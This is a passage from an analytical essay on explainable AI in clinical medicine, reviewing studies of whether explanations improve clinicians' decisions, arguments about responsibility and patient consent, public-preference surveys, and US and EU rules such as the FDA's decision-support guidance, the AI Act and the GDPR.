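Showing the explanation with the recommended dose brought the clinicians' average choice 0.12 units closer than showing the dose alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose steadily, even though there was no clear evidence that the explanation had improved their doses.

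For ten cases, the team then shuffled the explanations so that factors such as age or blood glucose were paired with the wrong effects. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The team did not tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of AI assistance shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors.

This shows that people do read explanations and that bad ones can harm their decisions. But the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it would count as having benefited less. Losing confidence is a reasonable reaction to an explanation that makes no sense. The experiment would be more worrying if it showed that the doses got worse.

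### What the reviewers counted

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-four explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy. Of these, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no change, and one found harm.

This is weaker support for explanations than it looks, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI. We therefore can't tell from their total how many studies found that an explanation improved on the same AI without one. The 23 include, for example, the study of neurosurgeons, in which adding the saliency map to the prediction had no significant benefit.

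Most of the studies were also small. The median number of clinicians was ten, and one study had only one. In a small study, a couple of unusually good clinicians can produce a benefit that wouldn't appear in a larger group. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a small study that found no benefit.

The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk, and eight a low risk. These add up to 52, one more than the number of studies, so there is a small error somewhere. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the ratings partly reflect sample size.

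The more rigorous studies were less favourable to explanations. Besides the study of neurosurgeons, the low-risk group includes one of 45 emergency physicians who used AI with heat maps while treating patients. They didn't change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. The study's results don't separate the effect of the heat maps from the effect of the predictions, but they do show that doctors may not act on a good model even when it comes with an explanation. In another study of clinical use, which the reviewers did not place in the low-risk group, diagnosis improved significantly across three centres.

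Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when the AI was wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. These six studies are the most relevant to the dispute over false assurance, but they are far too few to settle it.

### Why the results differ

Ud Din and colleagues find heat maps the least promising type of explanation and prefer those that show similar cases or use medical concepts. In two studies of prostate scans, each with ten radiologists, saliency maps and similar methods got poor ratings and did not improve the detection of lesions. In a third, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with explanations based on medical concepts. The contrast is suggestive, but the studies were small and had different designs.

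The case for examples is weaker than the reviewers suggest. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred altered images, which showed what would have changed the AI's answer, over two kinds of heat map. But the participants were not experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. The reviewers also suggest that examples make people compare cases instead of just accepting an answer. In Xu's experiment, however, lay people who saw similar images were misled slightly more than those who saw heat maps. All the similar images had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so people saw no examples of other diagnoses to compare it with.

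A small study avoided this problem by showing ten clinicians evidence for and against each diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and they became better at judging when to trust the AI. The design seems promising because it gives clinicians reasons to doubt the output as well as to accept it.

Experience can matter too, but its effect differed between studies. Good explanations of insulin doses helped junior doctors most, and faulty ones hurt them most, presumably because they had less knowledge to check the explanations against. Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between years of experience and improvement. In Gaube's experiment, non-radiologists clearly benefited, but the radiologists' gain was not significant.

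The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on the model's accuracy. When the model is accurate, researchers can report a benefit from any explanation that makes people agree with it more often. A hospital that bought the software because of such a result would be taking a risk, because the same explanation could do harm if the model became less accurate after a change of scanner.

Explanations may help most when the clinician can check them against the patient. If the software explains a diagnosis of melanoma by outlining an irregular patch of pigment, a dermatologist can look at the patch and disagree. A hospital doctor has much less to check when a heat map covers half a lung. This would help explain why the dermatologists improved and Jabbour's clinicians were still misled. It may also explain Senoner's result, since a radiologist can look at the area the map highlights and decide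 whether there is a lesion.

The lay people could see that one half of the mole didn't match the other, but they didn't know that a harmless mole can look like that too. An explanation helps a clinician catch mistakes only if the clinician can check the stated feature and knows how strongly it points to the disease. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied how easy the explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same.

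Some clinicians don't use explanations to check the AI's advice. In interviews described by Rosenbacke and colleagues, some doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down, while others used them to confirm what they already thought.

### Is the assurance false?

Critics are right that explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. Jabbour's experiment and the one with 92 radiologists are good evidence of this for heat maps.

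It is less clear that explanations make clinicians accept more mistakes than they would with the AI's output alone. Lay people did so in Xu's experiment, but Jabbour's clinicians did slightly better with explanations than without them, even when the model was biased. However, Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the software added more detail, such as a map of the tumour, to its prediction. Their trust didn't change significantly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

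There is better evidence that explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In one study, six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions when they saw explanations. The insulin study fits this pattern, and how the team built its explanations raises another concern.

He and colleagues revised the explanations until they agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin. The original explanation listed the rise as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically backwards, and the revised one listed it as a reason for a higher dose. But the team had changed only the explanation, not the model that recommended the dose. If the model had in fact treated the rise as a reason to give less insulin, the revision would have hidden a dangerous fault from the doctors. A clinician reassured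 by such an explanation may be learning more about what specialists believe than about what the model does.

### From better decisions to better health

None of this shows whether explanations improve patients' health. Ud Din and colleagues found almost no research on that question, and none on whether clinicians get better at using explanations over time.

A gain in accuracy could also help patients in different ways. The dermatologists' 2.8-point gain could come from a 5.6-point rise in sensitivity, which would mean fewer missed melanomas, or from a 5.6-point rise in specificity, which would mean fewer harmless moles removed. Half of the images in that study showed melanomas, whereas most of the moles a dermatologist sees in a clinic are clearly harmless.

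To measure the effect on patients, researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the same AI with or without explanations. The trial would have to be large, because an explanation probably changes fewer decisions than the AI itself does. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 82.8%, and more if patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. They would need many more to detect a difference in deaths.

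## Do responsibility and consent require explanations?

Even if explanations never improved decisions, a doctor might still owe her patient one, or need one before anyone could fairly blame her for a mistake. No trial can settle these moral claims. It helps to consider them separately, because an explanation could be essential for one purpose and useless for another.

Hatherley and colleagues list three problems that Maya Krishnan distinguishes in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Each arises when a clinician cannot understand how a system reached its output:

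- **Justification.** She is not justified in accepting the output.
- **Antidiscrimination.** She cannot tell whether bias or a spurious pattern has corrupted it.
- **Reconciliation.** Like the radiologist, she has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

### Justification without reasons

Hatherley and colleagues think information about a system's reliability can sometimes justify a clinician in accepting or overriding its output. Theunissen and Browning (2022) make a similar point in *Putting explainable AI in context*, where they compare a network that detects melanoma with a doctor defending her own reliability. The network's makers can say nearly the same things as the doctor, who would say that she learned by looking at pictures under a supervisor, is better with some skin types than others, and makes mistakes but is usually right.

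The doctor, unlike the makers, could also say what worries her about this particular mole. But her remark would carry little weight if she had no training, so its credibility depends in large part on the general account of her training.

Blackman and Veerapen think a doctor is already practising evidence-based medicine if she appraises the testing of a black box as she would a drug trial. Applying the result to one patient is harder, especially if she disagrees with it.

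### Discrimination in a device that everyone understood

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Theunissen and Browning write that its developers tested it in a mostly white community. In late 2020, researchers compared its readings with arterial blood samples and found that it often overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin, which could make a dangerously ill patient look safe during the pandemic.

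Engineers knew how the oximeter worked, but that didn't prevent its bias, which researchers measured by comparing groups of patients. This supports Blackman and Veerapen's argument that bias comes from the data and the development process, and so affects explainable models as well.

One of the papers they quote objects that if a procedure is opaque, nobody can verify that a decision was free of prejudice. The objection is fair when a single patient complains. Group figures could show that the software misses more cancers in her ethnic group, but not whether her ethnicity affected her own result.

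Comparing groups and explaining the model both miss some biases. Kidney transplant records, for example, contain outcomes only for people who were well enough to receive a transplant, so neither method can show how the excluded patients would have done.

### One patient and two opinions

Suppose the radiologist takes a nodule for an old scar and puts the chance of cancer at 5%, but the software flags it. Suppose also that she would recommend a biopsy if the chance were above 20%. If the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, she can combine its flag with her own estimate:

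odds after the flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 5/95 × 0.9/0.1 ≈ 0.47

Odds of 0.47 are a probability of about 32%, so she should recommend the biopsy.

But those error rates are for all nodules. The software might do worse on the ones she takes for scars, finding only 40% of the cancers and raising false alarms on 20% of the benign ones.

| Of 1,000 nodules she rates at 5% (invented figures) | Using overall error rates | Using error rates for apparent scars |
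|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Harmless nodules flagged | 95 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Chance that a flagged nodule is cancer | 32% | about 10% |

With the second set of rates, she should not recommend a biopsy. The right error rates can therefore be enough for her to decide how much weight to give the flag, even if she doesn't know how the software works. For this she needs a record of how it performs when radiologists think cancer is unlikely, which suppliers rarely present prominently.

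She also needs a record of her own accuracy. If 15% of the nodules to which she gives a 5% chance of cancer turn out to be cancers, the chance of cancer after a flag is about 26%, even with the error rates for apparent scars, and the biopsy is worth doing after all.

A clinician who disagrees with the software's flag can't tell from error rates which of them is mistaken this time. The software may have responded to growth since last year that she overlooked, or to a surgical clip. Her estimate of who is right would be the same in both cases, though growth would be a reason to change her mind and a clip would be a reason to ignore the flag. An accurate explanation might show her which it was. Grote considers opacity damaging in two places, joint decisions like this one and the attempt to build models that generalise.

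Calling her situation "rationally irresolvable" is still an exaggeration, because she can compare the scan with last year's, ask a second radiologist, or repeat it in three months. A doctor treating a stroke doesn't have time for these checks and may have to act on the error rates alone.

Error rates don't determine the 20% threshold either. A lung biopsy can cause a collapsed lung, and a patient who fears cancer more than the procedure might want a biopsy at a 10% chance of cancer.

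### Who answers for a mistake?

A doctor who makes a mistake by following a black box may say that she couldn't have known better. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen asks how we can call for "ultimate human responsibility" while depriving doctors of the means to live up to it. Another fears that doctors will follow the software to avoid having to justify disagreeing with it.

Blackman and Veerapen reply by comparing AI to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them responsibly by weighing them against everything else they know about the patient. They argue that a decision should be judged morally by how the doctor made it, since good decisions can turn out badly. They prefer this comparison to the more common one with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics.

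The comparison with guidelines shows that a doctor can responsibly act on advice whose grounds she hasn't checked. But she can still read a guideline's conditions and judge whether it suits her patient. Suppose one recommends a blood thinner for patients over 65 with a certain heart rhythm. Even if the panel gave no evidence, the doctor can remember that her patient has a bleeding ulcer and conclude that the panel did not have such people in mind. If software has already applied its own criteria and recommended the drug for this patient, she may not know whether the ulcer affected the result.

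Another paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review offers a thought experiment. The same fault in a well-tested system harms two patients in the same way, but only one of their doctors could interpret the system. If we hold that doctor more accountable, interpretability is relevant to accountability.

We would probably hold the doctor responsible if the explanation had listed the postcode of a factory that she knew had closed, so an explanation gives a doctor more to answer for. When a doctor has no explanation, the company and the hospital can still answer for what happens to the patient. The company chose the training data, and the hospital chose to buy the software and decided how closely to monitor it. The people who made those decisions can explain them.

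The critics are right that it would be unfair to blame a doctor for errors she had no way to detect. An explanation makes blaming her fairer only if it helps her detect them, and the experiments with heat maps give little reason to think heat maps do.

### What must a patient know before consenting?

On one view, a patient needs to know the benefits, risks and alternatives before she consents. A stricter view is that she also needs some idea of how the software arrived at its advice, so that she can judge whether the advice suits her.

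Blackman and Veerapen support the less demanding view by pointing out that doctors already give diagnoses they can't fully explain. Some diseases are idiopathic, meaning they have no known cause. Others are diagnosed by exclusion, meaning doctors rule out the alternatives because no test can confirm the disease. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. They suspect a double standard, because patients with such diagnoses still consent to treatment, and the literature on black-box AI doesn't discuss whether that consent is valid.

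This argument has a gap, because the cause of a disease is different from the grounds for a diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis can't say why the patient's lungs are scarring, but she can point to the scarring and list the causes she has ruled out. The radiologist's flag presents the opposite problem, since doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody can say why the software flagged this nodule.

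The comparison does show that valid consent doesn't depend on knowing the cause. For the nodule, a biopsy would supply the missing grounds before anyone asked the patient to agree to surgery. To decide about the biopsy, she mostly needs to know the chance of cancer, the risks of the procedure, and what happens if she waits.

Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about software that recommends treatment. If the doctor has other reasons for the treatment, she can explain those to the patient. If she has none, she couldn't assess the software's explanation and would have to rely on the software's test record. But a doctor can spot some errors in an explanation without knowing which drug is best, such as the use of another patient's blood result.

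Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make the cancer significantly less likely to return. The staff pressed her to accept but couldn't tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, which factors it used, or when it was last evaluated.

This is only one anecdote, but it helps show what information was missing. The patient was weighing the misery of more chemotherapy against a lower risk of recurrence, so she needed to know how much lower. If the risk fell from 20% to 15%, 20 patients would have to go through another round to spare one of them a recurrence. She also needed to know whether the figure came from patients like her. A list of feature attributions would have given her neither piece of information. Better software wouldn't have helped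 much if the staff still treated its prediction as an instruction.

Some authors want reasons for the patient's sake, whatever the patient decides. One paper in the review argues that a doctor who can say how she reached an upsetting diagnosis may help the patient accept it, and preserves some of the patient's dignity. This seems right, but it is an argument for doctors who can explain their own thinking, which might draw on much more than the software.

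### What patients want to find out

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current explanation methods often answer a question the patient didn't ask. They draw on Passmore, who wrote in 1962 that "All men are mortal" does not explain to an adult why Jones died, because an adult already knows that. A good explanation supplies what a particular person is missing. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, likewise treat explainability as varying with audience and purpose.

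Suppose a patient asks why staff used contrast for her ultrasound. A doctor could truthfully reply that contrast reflects sound waves strongly and so reveals blood flow. But the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctor suspects cancer.

Ploug and Holm identify three interests that a patient may have when she hears a serious diagnosis:

- **Certainty.** She is about to make a major decision and wants to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right. She needs to hear how accurate the software is, and why the doctor did or didn't follow it.
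- **Surprise.** She expected something else, perhaps because her neighbour had the same symptoms and a milder disease. She needs to hear why the evidence points to this diagnosis and not to the one she expected.
- **Suspicion.** She thinks something has gone wrong. She may be worried about racial bias, or about who profits from the software, and the doctor has to find out which before she can answer.

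They claim that most explanation methods describe how a system works in general, not why it gave one patient a particular result, but LIME, SHAP and saliency maps all explain single outputs. Their point about surprise still holds, because a list of features that favoured one disease may not explain why the software rated another as less likely.

A patient who distrusts an AI diagnosis may want to contest it, and more information about the model may not satisfy her. Ploug and Holm think the grounds for contesting a result rarely come from an explanation method, and that a patient may sometimes need a right to a second opinion. An independent doctor who examines her again can disagree with the software without knowing how it works.

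They also give an example in which an explanation would help. A patient learns that a certain test result is important to the model, but she knows she never had the test. Either the record is wrong or the software filled the gap with a guess. A list of the data the model used about her would have revealed this, and a hospital could give her that list even if the model is a black box.

### Reasons to trust the makers

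Many of the patients' questions are about the people behind the software. Theunissen and Browning would answer them with an institutional explanation, which gives clinicians reasons to rely on a system by describing how its makers designed, tested and maintain it. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum's remark that patients sign a surgical consent form because they already trust the surgeon's years of training, certification and oversight by other doctors.

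For the chemotherapy system, such an explanation would cover the information the staff lacked. It would also state the value judgements in the design, such as how many unnecessary treatments the makers were willing to accept for each recurrence prevented. Engineers can't determine the acceptable number by measuring accuracy, and Theunissen and Browning warn that doctors who decide it alone risk paternalism and overtreatment.

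These explanations can become outdated. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, doctors knew far more, and both the virus and the patients had changed. It was no longer reasonable to keep using the model without an independent test. An institutional explanation should therefore include the date of the next audit.

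They also apply the idea to the pneumonia model and its asthma rule. Feature attribution would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the prediction, whereas the makers could have told doctors that the prediction assumed the usual care. But somebody has to discover such a problem before anyone can document it, and researchers discovered this one by reading the rule. Institutional explanations depend on people who look inside models as well as people who test them.

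Accounts of how a model was built and tested also usually come from the company selling it. Even if Epic had given a confident account of how it built and tested its first sepsis model, hospitals would still have needed the study in Michigan.

### What people say when they have to choose

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers chose to resemble the population of England. Over five days they heard from expert witnesses, questioned them and debated. They then chose between three imaginary automated systems in each of four settings.

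| Votes out of 36 | Diagnosing stroke | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical settings, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other settings, they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant improve or an offender reform. Jurors still worried about who would be responsible if an automated diagnosis proved fatal.

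The kidney vote is awkward for philosophers who think that those rationing treatment owe everyone their reasons. But the juror's lottery remark is about winning, and a patient who is repeatedly passed over might disagree with it.

The exercise's design may have favoured accuracy in medicine. The witnesses for the medical settings included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses for recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The organisers also chose accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real products. The votes show what people prefer when requiring an explanation greatly reduces accuracy, which happens less often with patient records than the exercise might suggest.

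In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 people. In representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, people rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged over many uses. They rated it about 1.5 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, and about 0.6 points higher when the AI was allocating something scarce. An experiment with 84 people varied stakes and scarcity separately, for uses such as allocating vaccines, and confirmed that each affected the ratings.

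When people had to choose between accuracy and explanations, however, they put accuracy first, under the same conditions that made them want explanations: high stakes and scarce resources. These preferences are consistent, because a patient with suspected cancer has more reason than someone sorting holiday photographs to want both an explanation and the right answer.

Other surveys use conjoint analysis, in which people choose between imaginary systems that differ in several features, and researchers work out how much each feature influenced the choices. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) used this method in Denmark for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Respondents gave the most weight to a doctor having final responsibility for the decision, and the second most to explainability.

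A survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues seems to contradict the British juries. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), explainability accounted for 26.6% of the patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% versus 16.0%). About 42% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decisions.

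Percentages like these depend on the options that researchers offer. If every hypothetical system is between 90% and 95% accurate, accuracy will seem less important than if some are wrong half the time. The jurors were choosing between systems that were better and worse than a human expert, so it isn't surprising that accuracy dominated their choices. The patients were also considering skin disease, which often leaves time for questions, unlike a stroke.

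Doctors may feel differently from the public. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked whether they would accept lower accuracy in exchange.

People clearly care whether a doctor makes the final decision. The Danish survey supports this, as does *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025), in which ten Danish patients were interviewed and accepted AI in general practice as long as their own doctor remained central. It is less clear that a doctor's involvement makes people want fewer explanations. In one of Nussberger's studies, half of 170 participants read about AI that made recommendations and half about AI that made decisions. The two groups rated explanations about equally important, though the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

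Surveys like these can guide a hospital that is choosing between two products, but they are less useful to a doctor treating an individual patient, because patients vary in how much they want to know, as Blackman and Veerapen point out from their own experience. Five of the 36 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation of a stroke diagnosis, even if that meant a less accurate diagnosis, and a doctor whose patient feels the same way can't answer her by citing the majority.

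## What do regulators and courts require?

Patients usually have no legal right to the reasons for an AI diagnosis. Most law on clinical AI concerns whether the software works or what its makers have disclosed about it. The few rules that require reasons for an individual result mostly cover decisions made without a doctor or uses other than diagnosis.

| Rule | What it mainly demands | Position at the end of 2026 |
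|---|---|---|
| US device authorisation | Evidence of performance | In force |
| US exemption for some decision-support software | Information about the system, and some reasons for each output | In force, with a new official reading since January 2026 |
| US certification of health record systems | Information about predictive tools | Requirement ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Evidence of performance | In force |
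| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information about the system | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for one decision | Doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Reasons for one output, if the decision is automated | In force |
| Malpractice law | Reasonable care by the doctor | Few decided cases involve AI |

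### Permission to sell an opaque device

In the United States, a company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell diagnostic software, but none of the three routes to getting it requires a model that people can understand. The most common route, 510(k), requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective.

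In 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, software that looks for cancer in images of prostate biopsies, through the De Novo route. Innani and colleagues mention it as an approved product in a field that relies on opaque networks. In the main study, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images with and without the software, and their sensitivity was about seven percentage points higher with it. The software marks the spot most likely to contain cancer but does not explain why it chose that spot.

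The FDA encourages companies to disclose more through non-binding principles on transparency, which it published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. Under these principles, makers should tell users about a product's purpose, development, performance and limitations. They should also explain its logic "when available", which allows for cases where it isn't.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar emphasis. Before most diagnostic software can go on sale, its maker must produce a clinical evaluation, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product.

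### An exemption for software that shows its basis

Some American decision-support software needs no permission from the FDA at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
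4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The radiologist's software analyses scans, so it fails the first condition no matter how well it explains its results. For software that works from patient records, the fourth condition is the closest American law comes to requiring an explanation.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, sets out how the agency reads that condition. It recommends that makers tell users in plain language:

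- who should use the software, and for which patients
- what data it needs, and of what quality
- how the developers built and validated it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Most of this information describes the system. The facts about the patient come closer to giving reasons for a particular output. The FDA adds that users benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient, for instance by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline.

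The FDA gives the example of a program that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA would still treat it as a medical device, because users couldn't tell exactly what information it considered, whether its test data were independent and representative, or which key variables influenced its recommendations.

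A black box might meet the condition if a method such as SHAP supplied the key variables. The FDA includes machine learning among the approaches a maker may describe, but it sets no standard for how faithfully the listed variables must reflect the model's workings. A maker could therefore follow the recommendations and still give doctors a misleading explanation.

The agency also excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, since clinicians would have little time to review its basis and would be more likely to over-rely on it. A tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency also regulates sepsis alarms as devices. On this reading, Epic probably couldn't have exempted its first sepsis model by publishing the formula.

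The statute doesn't mention urgency, and the guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree. Before 2026, the FDA attached this limit to the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that moving it to the fourth condition doesn't change the FDA's overall approach, and that companies still don't know which decisions count as time-critical.

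Another change does loosen the rules. The FDA previously treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. It now says it won't enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unusual that the agency made changes this large without seeking public comment.

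Software that fails the fourth condition counts as a device, and its maker will often need to show the FDA evidence of performance. The exemption therefore lets an explanation replace a regulator's check. This is reasonable for a program that looks up a published guideline, because a doctor can check the guideline herself. It is harder to defend for a program that learned patterns from records, because clinicians in experiments often missed an AI's mistakes even when they were given an explanation.

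### Labels for predictive tools

The federal government is withdrawing a rule that has given American hospitals another source of information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a programme that certifies electronic record systems. The programme is voluntary for companies, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

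The 2024 HTI-1 rule required makers of certified systems to supply "source attributes" for predictive tools, often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes such as the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. In a letter opposing withdrawal of the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels.

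ONC proposed dropping the cards in December 2025 and did so in its HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026. The rule removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that, for the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports of little engagement by most clinical users.

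A doctor with a full clinic probably won't read about a tool's training data, but that is a weak reason to stop collecting the information. The committee that decides whether to buy the tool needs to read it only once, and could learn that hardly any of the training patients resembled the hospital's own, which no doctor would discover from a single alert.

Hospitals can still demand the same details in their contracts, and Legal 500 expects these demands to matter a great deal. A small rural hospital may have less success getting the details than a large chain. Makers that rely on the Cures Act exemption also have a reason to keep publishing much of the information, because the FDA's recommendations overlap with the model card.

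### Interpretation and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess it, as it would for the radiologist's software. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients.

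Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the people using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state its purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

"Interpret" could mean knowing why the software flagged a particular nodule, or only knowing what a flag means and how often flags are right. The second, less demanding reading fits the rest of the article better, because the article requires information about a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". That qualification would make little sense if every high-risk system had to explain each output.

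Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The Act mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid but doesn't require a saliency map or any other method. A radiologist who knew that the software often misses cancers in scarred lungs might oversee it better than one who saw only the red patch a saliency map draws on the scan.

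Article 86 goes further by giving the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

But the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III. It doesn't cover software that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, so the patient with the nodule couldn't use it. If an emergency triage system put a patient at the back of the queue, that patient might be able to use the right, even if the system was also a medical device.

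An answer under Article 86 wouldn't necessarily explain the network either. The hospital could tell the patient what score she received, what cut-off it used, and what else the staff considered. It is uncertain whether that is enough when the staff simply followed the score.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. Products already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their makers later change the design significantly.

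Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties take effect only through later rules made under the device laws. If lawmakers accept this, those rules will matter more than the wording of Article 13.

### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU one right to reasons. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation makes such a decision about someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

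A radiologist who weighs an AI's flag against the scan and the patient's history isn't making a solely automated decision. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. If a hospital's staff followed a sepsis score almost every time, a patient could argue that the score was itself an automated decision.

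In February 2025, the court explained what counts as "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, but telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result could be.

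A hospital could give that kind of answer about a black box. For the patient whose lactate result came from someone else's blood, staff could rerun the model without that result and tell her that she would have fallen below the cut-off for treatment. An answer based on her SHAP scores would have wrongly suggested that the result did not affect her treatment.

The word "actually" could therefore be a problem for some post hoc explanations. If a method describes principles that the model didn't apply, the organisation arguably hasn't given the person the explanation the law requires, however readable it is. This inference comes from a credit case, and courts have not yet tested it on medical software. The approach also suits scans less well than blood results.

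Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's, so a supplier can't refuse all explanation simply because it owns the algorithm.

### Following or rejecting the flag

A doctor is liable for malpractice if her care falls below the standard expected of a competent doctor in her position and this injures the patient. No general rule makes it negligent to use software whose outputs she can't explain. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to use this software for this patient, and whether she responded reasonably to its output.

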